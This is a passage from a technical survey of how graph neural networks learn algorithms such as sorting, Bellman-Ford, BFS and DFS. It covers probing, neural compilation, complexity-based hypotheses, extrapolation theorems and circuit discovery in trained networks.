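A sorted list at step 4 shows that the output decoder can extract the order from the hidden state. It doesn't show that the processor had finished sorting by then, because the decoder scores every pair of elements and may do some of the sorting itself. If the hidden states contained only the raw values 5, 2, 8 and 1, a decoder that used the message formula above as its score would still find the right predecessors for 5, 2 and 8 without any messages. The sorting decoder of Ibarz and colleagues favours valid orderings,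 so it could also turn roughly correct scores into an exactly sorted list.

Early decoding also can't show that the network uses what the decoder finds. The network may keep the order that is readable at step 4 until the end, or it may recompute the order from the input at every step. Replacing the input list after step 4 could separate these possibilities. The final answer would match the original list if the network had stored the order, and the new list if it had recomputed it.

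Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that an early solution doesn't mean the network stops working, that it doesn't identify the sorting procedure, and that they applied the decoder at steps where it isn't normally used. Their narrower conclusion, that the hidden states do not closely track insertion sort, is safer because it rests on the poor hint predictions as well as the early answers.

Failures to decode early are even harder to interpret. The output decoder learned to read only last-step states, so it could miss an answer stored in a different arrangement at step 4. A pointer that appears to settle at step 40 may have settled at step 5, but in a form the decoder couldn't read until later. This could make a hint-trained network look more sequential than it is, especially as its hidden state must also serve the hint decoder at every step. Researchers could train a new decoder for each step, but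 it would have to be simple, because a powerful one might sort the list on its own.

### Matching states for equivalent inputs

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also ran a test that needs no decoder. They took pairs of 64-element lists with the same relative order but different values. After each step, they picked an element from one list, found the element with the most similar hidden state in the other list, and checked whether the two had the same rank. For example, if the lists were (5, 2, 8, 1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1), the state of 5 should be closest to the state of 0.6.

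Hidden states that recorded only raw values would do badly on this test, because two random lists seldom have nearly the same value at the same rank. For lists of 64 values drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the nearest value would have the right rank only about one time in nine.

Even without the contrastive loss, the hint-free network relied mainly on relative order. Trained only on sorted answers, it had mostly stopped distinguishing lists that every comparison sort treats alike. This is the more interesting result because nothing in the training directly rewarded it. Adding the contrastive loss made the matches more reliable and made them appear sooner, but that improvement is partly built in, since the loss rewards this kind of similarity.

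This fits with pointers that settle early, but it doesn't identify an algorithm, since insertion sort and a one-round sorter could both pass.

### The geometry of Bellman-Ford

Sorting leaves a lot of room for shortcuts because every element can exchange messages with every other, while shortest paths leave less when messages travel only along a graph's own edges. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) studies hidden states in networks trained on Bellman-Ford with hints for both predecessors and distances. Most of the work uses a pointer graph network simplified until its only nonlinear operation is the maximum in its aggregation, which is still enough to express the algorithm.

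To compare whole graphs, Mirjanić and colleagues took the maximum over the nodes in each coordinate, which gives one vector of 128 numbers per graph and step. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Over all the steps of random graphs, three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly over all 128 directions, three would account for 2.3%.

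Most of this variation is movement from one step to the next, which all the graphs share. When Mirjanić and colleagues treated each graph's whole path through the steps as a single point, three directions accounted for 63.5% of the variation. Taking the minimum over the nodes gave nearly identical figures. But any such summary discards most of the differences between nodes, and a set of predecessor pointers consists of those differences, so the low dimension describes the overall course of a run more than the algorithm's state.

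They learned more from graphs on which Bellman-Ford makes the same choices. Multiplying all the weights by one number is the simplest way to make such graphs, and the resulting states lay along a one-dimensional curve. A second way comes from Johnson's shortest-path algorithm. Give every node u an arbitrary number h(u) and change each weight to

ŵ(u, v) = w(u, v) + h(u) − h(v)

Along any path from s to v, the numbers of the nodes in between cancel, so the length of every such path changes by the same amount, h(s) − h(v). The paths therefore stay in the same order from shortest to longest.

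In the three-node example from the first section, let h be 0 for s, 1 for a and 0.5 for b. The direct edge from s to a drops from 5 to 4, the edge from s to b from 1 to 0.5, and the edge from b to a from 2 to 1.5. The route through b now has length 2, still two less than the direct edge, so the choices at a are unchanged in both rounds.

These are the informative pairs that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's contrastive loss lacked for shortest paths, at least if the network is meant to learn Bellman-Ford. Dijkstra's algorithm visits nodes in order of distance, and the change can alter that order, so the pairs would not preserve every step of that algorithm.

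Mirjanić and colleagues reweighted eight random graphs many times each, and the network's states formed eight clearly separate clusters. They conclude that the network groups graphs on which the algorithm takes the same steps. But all the graphs in a cluster also have the same edges and similar weights, which alone might explain the clusters. A better control would change the weights by a similar amount but alter some of the algorithm's choices.

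Within each cluster, the states varied mainly along one direction. Mirjanić and colleagues tested whether the network uses this direction by changing the hidden states during a run, which gives stronger evidence than only reading them. Removing the component along this direction cut accuracy from 94% to 63%, while keeping only that component cut it to 72%. Adding noise along the direction reduced accuracy to 89%, compared with 93% for noise in a random direction, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to be strong evidence.

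The direction therefore carries information that the answer depends on. Mirjanić and colleagues had considered the possibility that moving along it would not affect the execution. One plausible explanation is that the direction encodes distances. Reweighting preserves the pointers but changes the distances, and the network's later comparisons depend on them.

### Stopping early, and running too long

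From about the fifth step, the hidden states hardly move and seem to approach what Mirjanić and colleagues call an attractor. The hidden states for graphs on which the algorithm runs the same way do not all end at the same point.

Cutting a run short greatly reduced accuracy, so Mirjanić and colleagues infer that their network processes each new node at the same step as Bellman-Ford does. In sorting, by contrast, half of the lists in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's experiment needed less than a third of the steps.

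However, part of that timing follows from how the nodes are connected. If messages travel only along edges, a node three edges from the source can't receive anything from it before the third step, whatever rule the network has learned. The test rules out a one-round shortcut, which was barely possible anyway, but not a different rule that also spreads outwards from the source.

Running the network for more steps than necessary also reduced accuracy, though by less. Extra rounds do no harm in Bellman-Ford, because the algorithm has already reached a fixed point. Mirjanić and colleagues suggest stopping when the hidden states converge, but the network would have to stop before extra steps make its answer less accurate.

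A similar problem explains most of its mistakes. Almost every node with a wrong final predecessor had the right one at some earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it. Bellman-Ford never replaces a correct predecessor with a wrong one. In one ten-node example, after four steps a Triplet-GMPNN had the right predecessor for every node it had reached. It needed a fifth step to reach the last node, but that step also changed three correct predecessors to wrong ones. In each case the old and new routes had similar predicted lengths, such as 1.41 and 1.45.

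To test whether the network had learned a simpler rule, Mirjanić and colleagues compared its answers with those of three flawed versions of Bellman-Ford. The first compared single edge weights instead of whole distances, the second shrank distances by a constant factor, and the third added a little noise to them. The network's answers were closest to those of the correct algorithm and clearly unlike those of the first version. This comparison covers only the network's outputs and rules out only the alternatives they tried.

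### Two weaknesses and two repairs

Mirjanić and colleagues trace the errors to two weaknesses. The first is a loss of resolution, which makes similar values hard to tell apart. They attribute this to the maximum, which passes gradients only through the winning message during training. If the wrong one of two similar messages wins, the network gets no signal about the other.

Their remedy is softmax aggregation, a weighted sum in which each message m_u has the weight

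exp(m_u / T) / Σ_w exp(m_w / T)

where the sum runs over all the messages to the node. The number T, called the temperature, controls how closely the result resembles a maximum. With T = 0.01, the value they used, messages of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50 get weights of about 73%, 27% and practically zero. The two close candidates both receive gradients, and the third still has no influence.

The second weakness is that the network handles values outside the training range poorly. When Mirjanić and colleagues halved the chance of an edge between two nodes from 0.5 to 0.25, paths became longer and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down the edge weights restored accuracy, so the longer distances caused the drop, not the sparser connections. Every node with a predicted distance above 1.5 got the wrong predecessor. To reduce the problem, they multiply the hidden state by 0.9 at each step, which keeps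 its values closer to the training range.

Softmax aggregation raised the simplified network's accuracy on the sparser graphs to 96.5%. In Triplet-GMPNN, tested on all 30 CLRS-30 tasks, softmax improved accuracy over the unchanged network on 15 tasks, decay on 10 and the two combined on 11. Mirjanić and colleagues report improvements on a majority of tasks, but that counts the best of the three versions for each task. The combination raised accuracy on Floyd-Warshall from 9% to 33%, while softmax lowered it on insertion sort from 69% to 61%. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

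Triplet-GMPNN already handled long distances well on Bellman-Ford, so decay had little room to improve its results there. With decay, its average on that task fell from 98.7% to 84.5%, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points over five runs. Those figures are consistent with four runs near 98.7% and one near 28%.

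## Comparison with a network compiled from the reference algorithm

A trained network's hidden states are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance what they would look like if the network followed the reference algorithm. In *Mind the Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) built a network for comparison by working out, without any training, weights that make a graph attention network run BFS or Bellman-Ford exactly. They call this neural compilation because it translates an algorithm into weights, much as a compiler translates source code into machine instructions.

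A compiled network proves that the design can express the algorithm, so if training doesn't find it, the design's limits can't be the reason. An earlier compiler, *ALTA*, was used in the same way for transformers, the networks behind language models. It showed that they can represent methods for addition and parity that work at any length, and it provided tools to study why training may still fail to produce them.

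### Bellman-Ford in four numbers per node

The smallest compiled Bellman-Ford network has about 500 weights, and its hidden state has only four numbers per node:

- **dist**, the length of the shortest path found so far
- **visited**, which is 1 if the search has reached the node and 0 otherwise
- **π**, the position number of the node's predecessor
- **id**, the node's own position number

In a graph attention network, each node scores its neighbours, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the neighbours send. The compiled network uses this average to find a minimum. In outline, node v gives each reached neighbour u the weight

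α_u = exp(−c × (dist_u + w_uv)) / Σ_x exp(−c × (dist_x + w_xv))

where c is a large constant and the sum runs over all the reached neighbours x. Almost all the weight goes to the neighbour that offers the shortest route. Node v then sets its dist to the length of that route and its π to that neighbour's id. Unreached neighbours get practically no weight, so the network doesn't need to store infinite distances. A node with no reached neighbours attends to itself and keeps its old state.

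Take the three-node graph from the first section, where the edge from s to a has weight 5, the edge from s to b weight 1 and the edge from b to a weight 2. If s, a and b have the position numbers 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the states (dist, visited, π, id) are:

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| a | (–, 0, 0.33, 0.33) | (5, 1, 0, 0.33) | (3, 1, 0.67, 0.33) |
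| b | (–, 0, 0.67, 0.67) | (1, 1, 0, 0.67) | (1, 1, 0, 0.67) |

In round 2, node a compares 0 + 5 through s with 1 + 2 through b. With c = 10, all but about two billionths of the weight goes to b. At the end, the output decoder converts each π into a pointer to the node with the nearest position number.

The compiled BFS is almost the same, but it leaves out the distances and selects the reached neighbour with the smallest position number, which is how the benchmark breaks ties.

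Saldyt and Kambhampati made two changes to the standard network that make compilation easier, though neither is strictly necessary. They added edge weights to the information that nodes pass on, so that distances can accumulate. They also added a table of fixed biases to the attention scores, which makes it simple to direct a node's attention to itself by default. The table has an entry for every pair of nodes, so the network works only on graphs of one size.

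Storing everything in single numbers makes the compiled network fragile, a problem known as the scalar bottleneck. Suppose the routes to a through s and b had lengths of 1.41 and 1.45. With c = 10, the weights would be about 60% and 40%, and π would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27. The nearest position number is 0.33, so a would point to itself instead of to s or b. A larger c prevents this, but π must still be very precise. In a graph of 64 nodes, neighbouring position numbers are 1/64 apart, so an error of 0.008 can move a pointer to the wrong node.

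### How closely trained networks match

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph attention networks with 128 numbers per node on CLRS-30 graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, and repeated the baseline training at least 128 times. They measured faithfulness by trace prediction accuracy, which is how well the network predicts the hints at each step, and by attention accuracy, which is how well its attention matches that of the compiled network. In the example, the compiled network's attention for node a is entirely on s in round 1 and entirely on b in round 2.

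For both BFS and Bellman-Ford, the trained networks predicted the trace well only in the early steps. Their attention resembled the compiled pattern only slightly at first, and less later.

Success in the early steps is weak evidence for either Bellman-Ford or BFS. In the first round, only the source has been reached, so all its neighbours point to it, whatever the edge weights are. The two algorithms begin to differ only when a node has to compare two routes.

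The later failures are puzzling in BFS, because the final answers are nearly all correct. The parent pointers at the end of the trace are the same as the final answer, so a network that outputs the right parents must encode them in some form in its last hidden state. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the network may represent the search adequately but have difficulty decoding it into hints. Poor hint predictions alone therefore don't show that a network fails to represent the search.

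The attention results could also come from a network that followed Bellman-Ford until its attention departed from the compiled pattern. In the compiled Bellman-Ford, node a selects b again in every later round, although nothing changes. A trained network could instead keep the distance and predecessor it has already found and attend to something irrelevant. Its attention would then match the compiled pattern in early rounds but not in later ones.

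Saldyt and Kambhampati also compared faithfulness with effectiveness, their term for accuracy on the task, and found no strong relationship between the two across training runs for either algorithm. This is surprising if we want networks to be faithful so that they work on unfamiliar inputs. Olah (2025) raises that concern in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, noting that a simplified replacement for part of a network can reproduce the original outputs through a different mechanism and then generalise differently.

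However, the comparison had little chance of finding a relationship. Most BFS runs were close to perfect, so their accuracy varied little. In Bellman-Ford, no run of the standard network got above about 92%, and if all the runs were unfaithful, comparing them can't show how well a faithful network would do. The test graphs were also dense, like the training graphs, so a network with the wrong mechanism could still do well on them.

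### Accuracy with and without the trace

*ALTA* had explored training on execution traces as a more detailed form of supervision. Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained graph networks without hints to see whether the trace makes them more accurate. The table gives the average accuracy on the benchmark's larger graphs, the standard deviation between runs, and the accuracy of the best run.

| Algorithm | With hints (%) | Best | Without hints (%) | Best |
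|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 94.8 ± 7.2 | 99.7 | 98.7 ± 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6 ± 6.0 | 92.2 | 90.1 ± 1.2 | 91.8 |
| DFS | 11.8 ± 3.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 ± 2.5 | 20.6 |

All three averages are about four points higher without hints, but the two sets of runs are not directly comparable because the settings varied slightly among the runs with hints. Some of those runs used regularisation, an extra penalty meant to prevent overfitting. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that pooling the runs lowered the scores for BFS and Bellman-Ford and made them more variable.

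The best runs, which the weaker settings affect less, perform about equally well with and without hints. The table is therefore good evidence that these networks can learn BFS and Bellman-Ford without the trace, but weak evidence that the trace does harm. The hint-free runs also used the benchmark's standard setting, which removes both the hint loss and the feedback loop.

Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that the networks do not use traces as intended, either in training or when they run. The poor hint predictions in later steps support this for BFS and Bellman-Ford. The similar accuracy with and without hints is weaker support, since two networks can reach the same score in different ways.

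### Why DFS is so much harder

The largest gap in the table is between algorithms. With hints, the average score is 83 points higher on BFS than on DFS, although both searches visit the same nodes and differ mainly in the order they visit them. The DFS networks scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, so they fitted the task at those sizes and failed only on larger graphs.

The length of the trace can't explain the 83-point gap. DFS moves to one node at a time, while BFS reaches many nodes in a single step, so DFS traces are longer. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore wrote a sequential trace for BFS, in which the search adds one neighbour at a time. On the five-node graph used earlier, the ordinary trace reaches B and C together in its first step, whereas the sequential trace reaches B and then C. With the sequential trace, the network still averaged 92.9%, and its best run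 reached 95.6%. The longer traces may have lowered the score by a few points.

Another possible reason is that the DFS trace contains more kinds of information. The full trace records predecessors, which nodes the search has visited and when, the stack, and the edge it is exploring. Saldyt and Kambhampati cut this down to the predecessors and the state of each node, much like the BFS trace. Average accuracy barely changed, from 11.8% with the full trace to 11.7% with the simplified one, although they write that simpler traces slightly improved DFS.

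Neither control is conclusive. The sequential trace changes the order in which BFS records its results, but each node's parent still depends only on a short chain of earlier events, so a network can find parents in parallel without following the trace. In DFS, the answer itself depends on a long chain of decisions, however the trace is written.

The simplified DFS trace also makes the task harder in one respect, because it omits the search's current position. The network must infer that position from the remaining hints before it can predict the next move. The result shows only that this particular simplification doesn't help. Better hints could still help, and the redesigned hints of Jürß and colleagues greatly improved DFS performance on large graphs.

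### The NC-learnability hypothesis

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that training on examples works best for parallel algorithms, specifically those in the complexity class NC. A problem is in NC if a parallel computer can solve it for inputs of size n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Shortest paths are in NC because a computer can double the maximum path length it covers in each round. It starts with the shortest distances over at most one edge and joins pairs of paths to get the shortest distances over at most two edges, then four, then eight. Ten rounds are enough for paths of 1,024 edges. BFS distances are the special case in which every edge has weight 1. The DFS order is P-complete, so few computer scientists expect it to be in NC.

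The hypothesis predicts the order of the results, with BFS and Bellman-Ford far ahead of DFS. It also fits the sorting results, where the answer could be decoded from networks trained on a sequential algorithm well before the algorithm would have produced it. Sorting is in NC even though insertion sort processes one element at a time, because NC is a class of problems rather than algorithms.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) trained small transformers to search graphs and then analysed the method they had learned. The networks searched from all the nodes at once instead of following one path at a time. Their training didn't prescribe a parallel method, so this is evidence that some networks tend to learn such methods without being made to. It doesn't show that they can't learn sequential ones.

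Three algorithms are very few for a claim about a whole complexity class, and only one of them, DFS, lies outside it as far as anyone knows. Unlike the other two, DFS also has to backtrack and depends heavily on how the nodes are numbered, and one early mistake can change most of the remaining search. Any of these could make it hard to learn. Testing more problems inside and outside the class would help separate these possible causes.

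Other networks, such as FloydNet trained with hints, have also learned DFS well at the benchmark's test size. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that run a sequential algorithm at that size, at least with a suitable design. This makes the hypothesis more plausible as a claim about what is easy to learn than about what is possible to learn.

The definition of NC also doesn't match how a graph network computes. The method that puts BFS in NC doubles its range every round, but the compiled BFS and an ordinary message-passing network advance one edge per round. They need 1,024 rounds to cross a chain of 1,025 nodes. In the dense graphs of CLRS-30, most nodes are only one or two edges from the source, so the search is shallow because of the graphs as much as the algorithm.

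In SALSA-CLRS, the baseline BFS networks of Minder and colleagues did far worse on Delaunay graphs, where distances are much longer, than on random graphs of the same size. BFS is in NC on both kinds of graph, so the number of dependent steps that a typical input requires may predict success better than the complexity class does.

### Explanations based on the network's design

Saldyt and Kambhampati also considered whether the standard network's design prevents it from learning Bellman-Ford faithfully. In that network, edge weights affect how much attention a node gives to each neighbour, but the network doesn't add them directly to the information it passes on, so it is hard to keep a running total of distance. The network might instead encode distances indirectly through its attention or leave part of the calculation to the decoder.

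Adding edge weights to the messages raised the average on Bellman-Ford from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run improved only from 92.2% to 92.7%. The baseline is again the pooled figure, and removing the hints raised it by nearly as much, so the pooled settings could account for much of both improvements.

The design mattered far more in networks as small as the compiled one. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks with four numbers per node from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, the standard design averaged 39%, with a best run of 59%. The design with the changes that made compilation easier averaged 74%, with a best run of 89%. Some setting of this small network's weights solves the task perfectly, but no run reached it.

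When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train the compiled networks, which started with a perfect solution, average accuracy fell to between 80% and 83%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Some runs stayed at or near 100%, and the outcome depended strongly on the order of the training examples. They attribute the instability to the randomness of training on small batches and to the scalar bottleneck.

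They also mapped how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. The trained solutions lay in flatter regions than the compiled ones, so small changes to their weights raised the loss less. For DFS, they suggest that training tends towards a poor solution, but they say that the DFS maps do not support strong conclusions.

These results leave open whether training avoids Bellman-Ford or only this brittle way of encoding it. *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning* (Ong, 2023) describes a way to build an algorithm into a processor with many numbers per node and still guarantee correct results. This avoids the performance bottleneck of versions that pass single numbers. Training such a compiled network further would be a fairer test of whether exact solutions are unstable.

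### One compiled solution among many

A network can also follow the reference algorithm but look very different from the compiled network. It could store distances with the opposite sign, spread each distance over forty coordinates, or use a different scale. Saldyt and Kambhampati accept that a faithful network may represent the same information differently, but comparing attention step by step still favours networks that arrange the computation the way the compiled one does.

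A network may also run a different algorithm that works just as well. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found an example in networks trained to add two numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59. The networks usually placed the numbers around circles. An ordinary transformer then added the two angles, as if moving the hand of a clock. A transformer with fixed attention instead took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and read the answer from the midpoint's direction, a method that Zhong and colleagues call Pizza.

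The methods leave different marks on the scores for each possible answer c:

- Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

where k sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both formulas are largest at the correct answer, but Pizza's scores shrink when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula only 75%.

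Comparing that network only with a compiled Clock would have shown that it differed from Clock, but not what it did instead. Similarly, the trained Bellman-Ford networks' departure from the compiled attention is evidence against one implementation, but it doesn't show whether they use a different shortest-path algorithm, a loose approximation, or another form of Bellman-Ford. Comparing them with compiled versions of several rival algorithms would give more information.

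Interchange interventions can be used to search for an algorithm without assuming how the network encodes it. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) turned formal specifications into causal models and looked for the corresponding operations anywhere in the hidden states of trained transformers. They found all three operations that the specification prescribed, while deliberately wrong specifications did no better than chance. However, more than one algorithm can pass such a test perfectly on the same network.

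Saldyt and Kambhampati's two measures compare predictions and attention but don't intervene on the hidden state, so their trained networks could contain Bellman-Ford in a form that neither measure detects. *MINAR* does recover a circuit for Bellman-Ford from a different graph network.

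## Circuits that show Bellman-Ford learned from answers alone

The network in which *MINAR* found Bellman-Ford is unusual because the form of its circuit could be predicted from an existing theorem. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a certain kind of graph network must carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size if its training loss on a few small graphs is close enough to the minimum. The loss compares only the final distances with the correct ones, so training uses no hints.

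### What the theorem requires

The network passes messages in the usual way but aggregates them with a minimum. Each round has its own two small neural networks, one for messages and one for updates, whereas the CLRS baselines share one processor across rounds. Every node is also its own neighbour, at distance zero, so it can keep its old value. The input gives the source a distance of 0 and every other node a very large number to represent infinity.

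The target is the set of distances that Bellman-Ford holds after K steps. With K = 2, the network must output each node's shortest distance over at most two edges. The loss is

L = average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

where the second term is a sparsity penalty, which makes every parameter the network uses cost a fixed amount η. The theorem has three conditions:

- The training set includes a particular collection of small graphs, most of them paths.
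- η is positive but smaller than 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)), where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set, L the number of rounds and m the number of layers in each small network.
- The loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, with ε smaller than η.

The network's distances are then correct to within a fraction Mε on every graph whose total edge weight is less than the number that stands for infinity. For two rounds, two steps and two-layer networks, mL + mK + K is 10, so the error stays below 5%. (The proof as written ends with twice that margin.) The lowest possible loss is 10η, so anyone can check whether a trained network meets the third condition. Low training loss here guarantees accuracy on larger graphs, though it is ordinarily weak evidence of it.

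The phrase "answers alone" is only partly accurate. Several training graphs start partway through a run, with the first distance already filled in, so the network sees some intermediate states of the trace as inputs. With only two rounds, just one intermediate state lacks a target. If there were only one round (K = 1), the final answer and the hint would be the same.

### Why nothing but Bellman-Ford fits

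Nerem and colleagues introduce the argument with a one-round network that has only five parameters. Leaving out its ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, it computes

h_v = r × min over neighbours u of (p × d_u + q × w_uv + b) + c

This is one step of Bellman-Ford whenever r × p = 1, r × q = 1 and r × b + c = 0. For example, p = q = 2, r = 0.5 and b = c = 0 meet these conditions.

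Eight paths of one or two edges are enough to force these conditions. On a path with a single edge of weight a, the network's output at the far end is r × q × a + (r × b + c), and the right answer is a. The output is a straight line in a, so getting the right answer for two different weights forces r × q = 1 and r × b + c = 0. Paths whose second edge has weight zero fix r × p in the same way. The extra paths cover cases in which a ReLU or the stand-in for infinity interferes.

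The full theorem needs the penalty because a larger network could fit a handful of graphs in many ways. The proof first counts the parameters that Bellman-Ford requires. With two rounds, there are four small networks of two layers each, and every layer needs at least one non-zero weight, which gives eight. Each round needs one more because it must use both a neighbour's distance and an edge weight, bringing the total to ten.

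The next step is to show that no network with fewer than ten parameters can reach the permitted loss. One of the training graphs has two rows of nodes, v0, v1, v2 and u0, u1, u2. Edges along a row have weight 0, and edges that cross to the next position in the other row have weight 1. Starting from v0, the distance to v2 is 0 and the distance to u2 is 1. But v2 and u2 have the same two neighbours, v1 and u1, and each has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1. If either round leaves out the edge weights or the neighbours' distances, v2 and u2 get the same answer, and that error alone exceeds the permitted loss. An eleventh parameter would also make the loss too high, because it adds η, which is more than ε.

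With exactly ten non-zero parameters, each node's vector holds at most one non-zero number, and round k simplifies to

h_v = μ_k × min over neighbours u of (h_u + ν_k × w_uv)

The paths in the training set then fix the constants, except for one scale factor. The first round may multiply all distances by some number, provided the second round multiplies the edge weights by the same number and divides the final result by it.

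In the three-node graph from the first section, the edge from s to a has weight 5, the edge from s to b weight 1 and the edge from b to a weight 2. If the scale is 0.8, the first round stores 4 at a and 0.8 at b. In the second round, the route to a through b has a scaled length of 0.8 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, which is less than 4, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct distance, 3. The number stored at b is the Bellman-Ford distance multiplied by 0.8, and the second round uses it just as the algorithm would. This meets the "same mechanism" standard, which few studies in this field test.

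### Whether training gets there

The theorem describes networks with a very low loss but doesn't show that training will find one. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero parameters directly, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. So Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 penalty) in their experiments instead, and used squared error.

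Networks with one round reached the same training error, 0.002, with and without the penalty. But on test graphs with up to 200 nodes, their relative error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.21 without it. For networks with two rounds, the relative errors were 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The design therefore didn't lead to an accurate version of the algorithm without the penalty.

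Nerem and colleagues also ran the two-round network three times in a row to cover six steps of Bellman-Ford. On sparse graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error of the penalised network rose only slightly, from 0.0035 for one pass to 0.0041 for three. Without the penalty, it rose from 0.018 to 0.095.

The penalty mattered less in a narrower network that passes one number per node between rounds instead of eight. On graphs of the same size, the narrower network's error after one pass was 0.018 with the penalty and 0.031 without it. A narrow network has fewer wrong ways to fit the training data, so the penalty has fewer to remove.

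### Which other algorithms a graph network can learn

Wittig and colleagues examined how far this kind of guarantee extends beyond Bellman-Ford, which is an especially convenient case. Their general argument requires a finite training set with an example close to every possible input, under a suitable measure of distance between graphs. The penalty keeps the network's output from changing too quickly from one graph to a nearby one. If the algorithm's answer can't change quickly either, a network that is right on the training set must be nearly right everywhere.

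| Task | Result for standard message passing |
|---|---|
| Shortest distances over K steps from a marked source | Learnable, with a minimum |
| PageRank, cut off after a fixed number of steps | Learnable, with a mean |
| Knapsack problem with a limited number of items | Learnable, as a shortest-path problem |
| Shortest distances when nothing marks the source | Impossible |
| Total weight of a minimum spanning tree | Impossible, but learnable by a more expressive network |
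| Number of neighbours, without an upper limit | A sum can compute it, but the guarantee does not apply |

The knapsack problem is to choose the items with the highest total value within a weight limit. It becomes a shortest-path problem if each node stands for the number of items considered so far and the weight packed. One edge represents skipping the next item, and another, whose length is minus the item's value, represents packing it. The shortest path then gives the best selection.

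The impossible cases come from symmetry. In a ring of six identical nodes, every node receives the same messages in every round, so the network must give all six the same answer. If one node is the source but the input doesn't mark it, the network can't output the correct distances, which range from 0 to 3. Marking the source solves this problem, but finding a spanning tree can still be impossible. CLRS-30 gives every node its own position number, so these limits don't explain the failures on that benchmark.

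The last row of the table is a weaker negative result. The number of neighbours has no upper limit, so no finite training set comes close to every case. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this task, but that doesn't prove that a network can't learn it.

For Bellman-Ford itself, Wittig and colleagues reduced the training set to K + 1 paths and replaced the count of parameters with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can minimise. They assume exactly K rounds and a single number in each aggregation. The edge weights in the training paths and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with K, which could make long runs impractical. In their experiments with two and three rounds, the error did not grow as graphs went from 64 to 1,024 nodes, and an ordinary L1 penalty worked about as well as the weighted one. They still do not prove that gradient descent reaches the required loss.

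### How circuit discovery works

A theorem about low loss predicts ten connections, but finding them requires looking inside a trained network. The network in *MINAR* follows the design and training of Nerem and colleagues, and has two rounds and 18,240 connections between individual neurons.

The most direct way to find the important connections is to remove each one and measure how much the output changes, which takes a separate run for every connection. For each pair of inputs, attribution patching estimates the same effects from two runs of the network and one backward pass.

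The first input is an ordinary graph, and the second is a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges. For shortest paths, the corruption sets every edge weight to zero and swaps the starting distances. In the three-node graph, s normally starts at 0 and the other nodes at 1,000, which stands for infinity. In the corrupted copy, s starts at 1,000 and the others at 0. The score of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

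score(i → j) = (z′_i − z_i) × ∂D/∂z_j

where z_i and z′_i are the values of neuron i on the original and corrupted inputs, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. If the corruption raises neuron i by 2.5, and D grows by 0.2 for each unit of neuron j, the score is 0.5.

A gradient at a single point can be misleading, for instance when a ReLU is switched off there. A more careful version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 20 points on the straight line between the two inputs.

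In a graph network, the same neuron runs at every node and has a different value at each, which complicates scoring. *MINAR* averages the scores over the nodes of a graph, then over all the test graphs, and only then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel out. The formula as printed also omits the connection's weight, so a high score is only a reason to examine a connection.

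The method then builds the circuit one complete path at a time. It takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path with the largest total score that includes this connection, and adds that path. A circuit built this way can run as a network by itself, whereas choosing the top connections one by one can leave pieces that don't connect to the output.

### Ten connections out of 18,240

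The method recovered a circuit of ten connections, arranged as the theorem predicts. On 300 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a relative error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578, so it is enough to match the full network's accuracy on these graphs. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had circuits that did the same job with different neurons.

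Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871, so the circuit is also necessary. The size of that number means little, because the error for each node is |1 − true distance / predicted distance|, which becomes very large when the prediction is close to zero. Removing the only strong route from input to output would also ruin almost any network.

Ranking the connections by the size of their weights, instead of by the scoring formula, found the same ten, presumably because the penalty had pushed most of the other weights close to zero. This makes the result more convincing, because it doesn't depend on one attribution method, but it also means the circuit was easy to find.

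A person can follow the whole calculation through the ten connections, which leave little room for another method to run alongside it. This is stronger evidence for Bellman-Ford than a readable copy of the distances would be.

### The circuit shrinks after the network already works

The full network did well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The ten connections in the final circuit did not work alone until about epoch 3,000.

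| Epoch | Connections in a sufficient circuit | Relative error of that circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

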